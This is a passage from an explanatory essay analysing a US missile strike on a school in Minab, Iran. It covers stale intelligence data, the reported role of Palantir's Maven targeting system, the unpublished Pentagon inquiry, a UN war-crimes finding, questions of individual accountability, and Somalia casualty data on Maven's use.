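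There were other chances to catch the mistake besides the analyst's note. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database, but an automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder also reports that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Anyone planning a large campaign from this database had reason to expect some entries to be wrong.

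Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* says intelligence officers should update old DIA data with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China. Target vetting, a more formal check of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but The Decoder found it unclear whether anyone had started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a new campaign.

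Officers at CENTCOM reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from the DIA's entry without checking it against current images. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Someone approved the school as one of those targets, but no public account names that person.

The missiles struck during lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. Just Security reports three missiles. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second hit that room. Erfan counts only two missiles. The number matters because each additional missile may have been a chance to stop the attack. Recent versions of the Tomahawk can change course in flight, but this helps only if someone learns in time that the target is wrong.

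Counts of the dead also differ:

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

The first two figures come from *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), and the last from Egypt Independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published its figure less than two weeks after the strike. The UN mission had six months to check names, so its count is probably more reliable than the early ones.

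### What part the Maven Smart System played

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System goes further, combining satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the system in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Oman Observer article describes Claude as working with Maven without directly creating targets.

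Bloomberg's account gives Maven the largest role in the mistake. In Erfan's summary, staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, which used to take hours. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

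Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

CNN's reporting focused on the intelligence. In the July article that Egypt Independent carried, an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. According to Just Security, officials told reporters in March that an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely. CENTCOM declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked whether AI had a role.

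Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* places the least blame on the software. Former military leaders told Semafor that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance using intelligence and satellite images. AI is mostly designed to help find unknown or moving targets, so planners would not have needed it to find a naval base that had been in the same place for years.

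These accounts may be more compatible than they look. Planners could have put the compound in the database years earlier, and Maven could then have moved it to the top of a list on the day of the strike. People would then have made the original mistake, and Maven would have repeated it in what looked like new analysis. Just Security similarly suggests that AI may have "laundered" the old error by giving it a false look of analytical confidence.

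If Semafor's sources are right, time pressure is also a weaker excuse, because anyone could have checked a fixed site against a new image at any time in the seven years before the war. But according to Bloomberg's sources, the order for such a large assault came only in the last days of February, leaving staff little time to finalise the targets. Maven's records should show when the school was first proposed as a target, which would settle much of the disagreement.

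The disagreement with Palantir is partly about who was responsible for checking the entries. If nobody wrote down what Maven was supposed to detect, a company can reasonably refuse responsibility for a government's intelligence, and officers can reasonably expect an expensive targeting system to flag a ten-year-old entry. The Pentagon should have named an official to decide what Maven had to detect and to tell the staff.

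### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump nonetheless initially blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By 11 March, the New York Times had reported that a preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible.

The fuller investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. It reached CENTCOM in April. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. An official later said the delay was due to the need to examine the failures further. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence.

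The Associated Press reported in July that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. EconoTimes still described it as unpublished on 23 October.

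The Pentagon has good reason to keep some details secret, such as how it collects intelligence. But that doesn't explain why it could not publish the date of the last image anyone checked, or whether anyone asked for target vetting, especially since Iran already knows where the school was.

### The United Nations finding

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the school strike was an indiscriminate attack by US forces, and therefore a war crime. This is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need to convict, and the mission cannot try anyone.

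The mission concluded that US forces aimed at the school building. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring military facility had hit the school by accident, and found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, without verifying it properly. Accounts of an old database entry do not mention this intelligence. Planners may have had both the intelligence and the old entry. If so, someone had considered this site shortly before the strike and still hadn't looked at a current picture of it.

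Recklessness is central to the finding. The mission called the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target "beyond mere negligence". It concluded that the United States directed the strike at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

Lawyers who accept that the strike was unlawful still doubt the mission's war crimes reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects it, although its writer has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. A failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that a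 gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness.

The finding is difficult because it is about a country, but only individual people can be aware of a risk. The analyst who saw the changes in 2019 did not approve the strike, and the person who approved it may have known only that the database listed a naval building. Perhaps neither of them was reckless, even though together they knew enough for recklessness.

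There might be a better case against whoever approved the campaign's methods. Suppose commanders knew that the database contained many old entries and ordered 1,000 strikes from it within a day. If one entry in 200 was out of date, they should have expected about five strikes on the wrong kind of building, even without knowing which five. They could have avoided much of that risk by having someone check recent images. An investigator would need the briefings in which somebody told them how old the data was to show recklessness.

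A group of legal experts wrote that the strike probably violated the law of war. In a reply published by Just Security, other lawyers doubted that anyone had shown a violation. They argued that a mistake is unlawful only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances, and that deciding this required a more extensive inquiry. Their reply was fair in the spring, but it is less persuasive now that the Pentagon has conducted such an inquiry and withheld the results.

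The United States never answered the mission's three letters asking for information, according to Shalev. Its public defence is that nobody meant to hit a school. Defence Secretary Hegseth said in March that "we never target civilians", and Trump said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked the school. Neither statement addresses the mission's finding, which was recklessness rather than a plan to kill children. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which killed 22 people by most accounts. The United States denies carrying out that strike.

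Critics in the United States had made the point about intent long before the UN report. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued on 12 March that the preliminary findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", whether or not anyone had deliberately targeted a school.

### Where a responsible person could have been named

In Just Security's view, the officers who prepared the target, the lawyers and the commander shared the duty to verify it. When people share a duty, each may assume that someone else has carried it out. The military could have assigned this duty to one person at each of the following steps.

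| Step | Who could have answered for it | What an investigator would want to see |
|---|---|---|
| The school separates from the base | Whoever had to keep the DIA's Minab entry current | The entry's history and the date of the last real check |
| The analyst's note in 2019 | Whoever had to pass such notes to the target database | The note, its recipients and their replies |
| Cuts to civilian protection staff | Hegseth, who ordered them | The order and any warnings about its effects |
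| Preparing the target | The officer who drew up the coordinates | The date of the images on the officer's screen |
| Vetting | The official who could have asked for it | The request, or the reason for not making one |
| Checks by Maven | The official who told staff what it would detect | Its settings, the checks it ran and any warnings |
| Approval | The commander and the legal adviser | What each of them saw, and for how long |
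| The later missiles | Whoever could have redirected or cancelled them | Launch times and any report of the first hit |

The analyst seems to have done what the job required. The failure was in the connection between two databases, and it may be impossible to identify anyone who neglected it, because perhaps nobody had the job of connecting them. But somebody decided how long the replacement database could be delayed, and somebody decided to start a war using the old one.

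The staff cuts are easier to attribute. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. By Erfan's account, fewer than 20 people across the department still did this work, a cut of about 90%, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. One person spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have needed 333 hours, or about eight working weeks.

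A larger team might still have missed the school if it had worked from the same database. If it had caught the mistake, that would probably have been because its job was to look for civilians, while everyone else was looking for Iranian forces.

### What the human approver added

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision and that AI had helped with the targeting. He is probably right, since US doctrine leaves the decision to strike to commanders. But human approval gave little protection if the approver saw the same wrong entry as everyone before them. The approver would then have authorized the strike and could be held accountable for it, but would have added no new information about the building.

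Legal review has the same weakness. A military lawyer who reads that a target is a naval building will correctly conclude that forces may attack naval buildings. Just Security accepts that a review based on the DIA's label would not have revealed the error, and treats this as a failure of the system more than of the individual.

More time would not necessarily have helped either, because an approver could have studied the old label for an hour without learning anything. A few seconds might have been enough to notice a playground in a recent photograph. Automation bias may explain why nobody questioned the list, but anyone who did would also have needed a second source to compare it with.

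Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career and that even in 2017 he could hardly find people to fill posts. Commanders were obliged to check their intelligence even though the military had for years employed too few people to do it.

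The airbase has a small version of this problem in its map of the houses near the interceptor's firing zone. If a perimeter operator notes new houses in a shift diary that nobody else reads, the agent will keep using the old map. The commander should make one person responsible for the map and give each part of it an expiry date. Automatic mode should be unavailable over any area whose date has passed.

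Expiry dates would take more work to maintain in a national target database. If it held 10,000 fixed sites and an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each with a recent image, one full review would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. An army that can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day has the staff to do that. A harder objection is that an expired entry might stop an urgent and lawful strike. The commander could be allowed to override the expiry date if the log recorded the commander's name and reason.

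### Consequences and changes

As of autumn 2026, there was no public report that the military had disciplined or charged anyone over Minab. An investigator could still find that someone neglected a duty, and according to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic than a war crimes trial.

In a similar case the United States did act against individuals. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. An intelligence officer had doubts about the location, but the strike went ahead. Databases of places to avoid still had the embassy at its old address, so checking them didn't help. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid China $28 million for the damage, in addition to $4.5 million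 for the victims and their families. The measures were modest, but the government admitted the mistake and identified people who had contributed to it.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that CENTCOM has tightened its targeting process since Minab and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps and human review of anything odd.

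Even after a possible failure of AI, it makes sense to use AI to check for out-of-date targets, because it leaves staff fewer to examine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date. An automatic check catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 targets. Staff then have 59 targets to examine instead of 1,000. At an hour each, they could finish in a day with three people on each eight-hour shift.

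The tenth target becomes more dangerous, however, because staff may now take the lack of a flag as clearance. CENTCOM staff had reportedly made that assumption about Maven before the Minab strike. The check will also miss errors in the targeting software's database if it relies on the same data, so it needs current images or maps from another source. Whoever dismisses a flag should have to sign for that decision. The available accounts do not show whether CENTCOM's new procedures require a signature.

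### Early use of Maven in Somalia

One mistaken strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous in general. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept tried to find out by looking at Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) and *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi found no evidence that the image recognition had reduced harm to civilians.

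Airwars collects reports of strikes attributed to US forces, and Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, except for the last row, which is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
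| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. Software that finds more targets makes more strikes possible, so Maven could have contributed to both increases, but so could anything else that changed at the same time.

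Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. That alone would likely have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths. The comparison can't separate the effect of the looser rules from any effect of Maven because the two changes came almost together.

The numbers are also small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference between the two rates could easily arise by chance. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one strike that kills many people can change the average. The counts are minimums that include only reported deaths, and reporting may have become easier or harder over those four years.

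The analysis is still useful against the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced civilian deaths, we might expect to see some sign of it in Somalia, although looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Supporters of the technology have the burden of showing a benefit, and they would need stronger evidence than a comparison with this many other possible explanations.

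Individual cases don't settle the question either. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack that killed the friends, and the labourer lost an arm. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* reports that the military rejected the labourer's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven may have detected the vehicle correctly, but without the commander's records, nobody outside the military can tell whether he relied on Maven to decide that it was hostile.

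A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and area and under the same rules. It would also count the strikes that commanders called off after Maven revealed civilians, because casualty lists don't include the people who were spared. Only the Pentagon could supply that information, and it rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It would be enough to begin by adding one field to each strike record for the software and version that contributed to the target.
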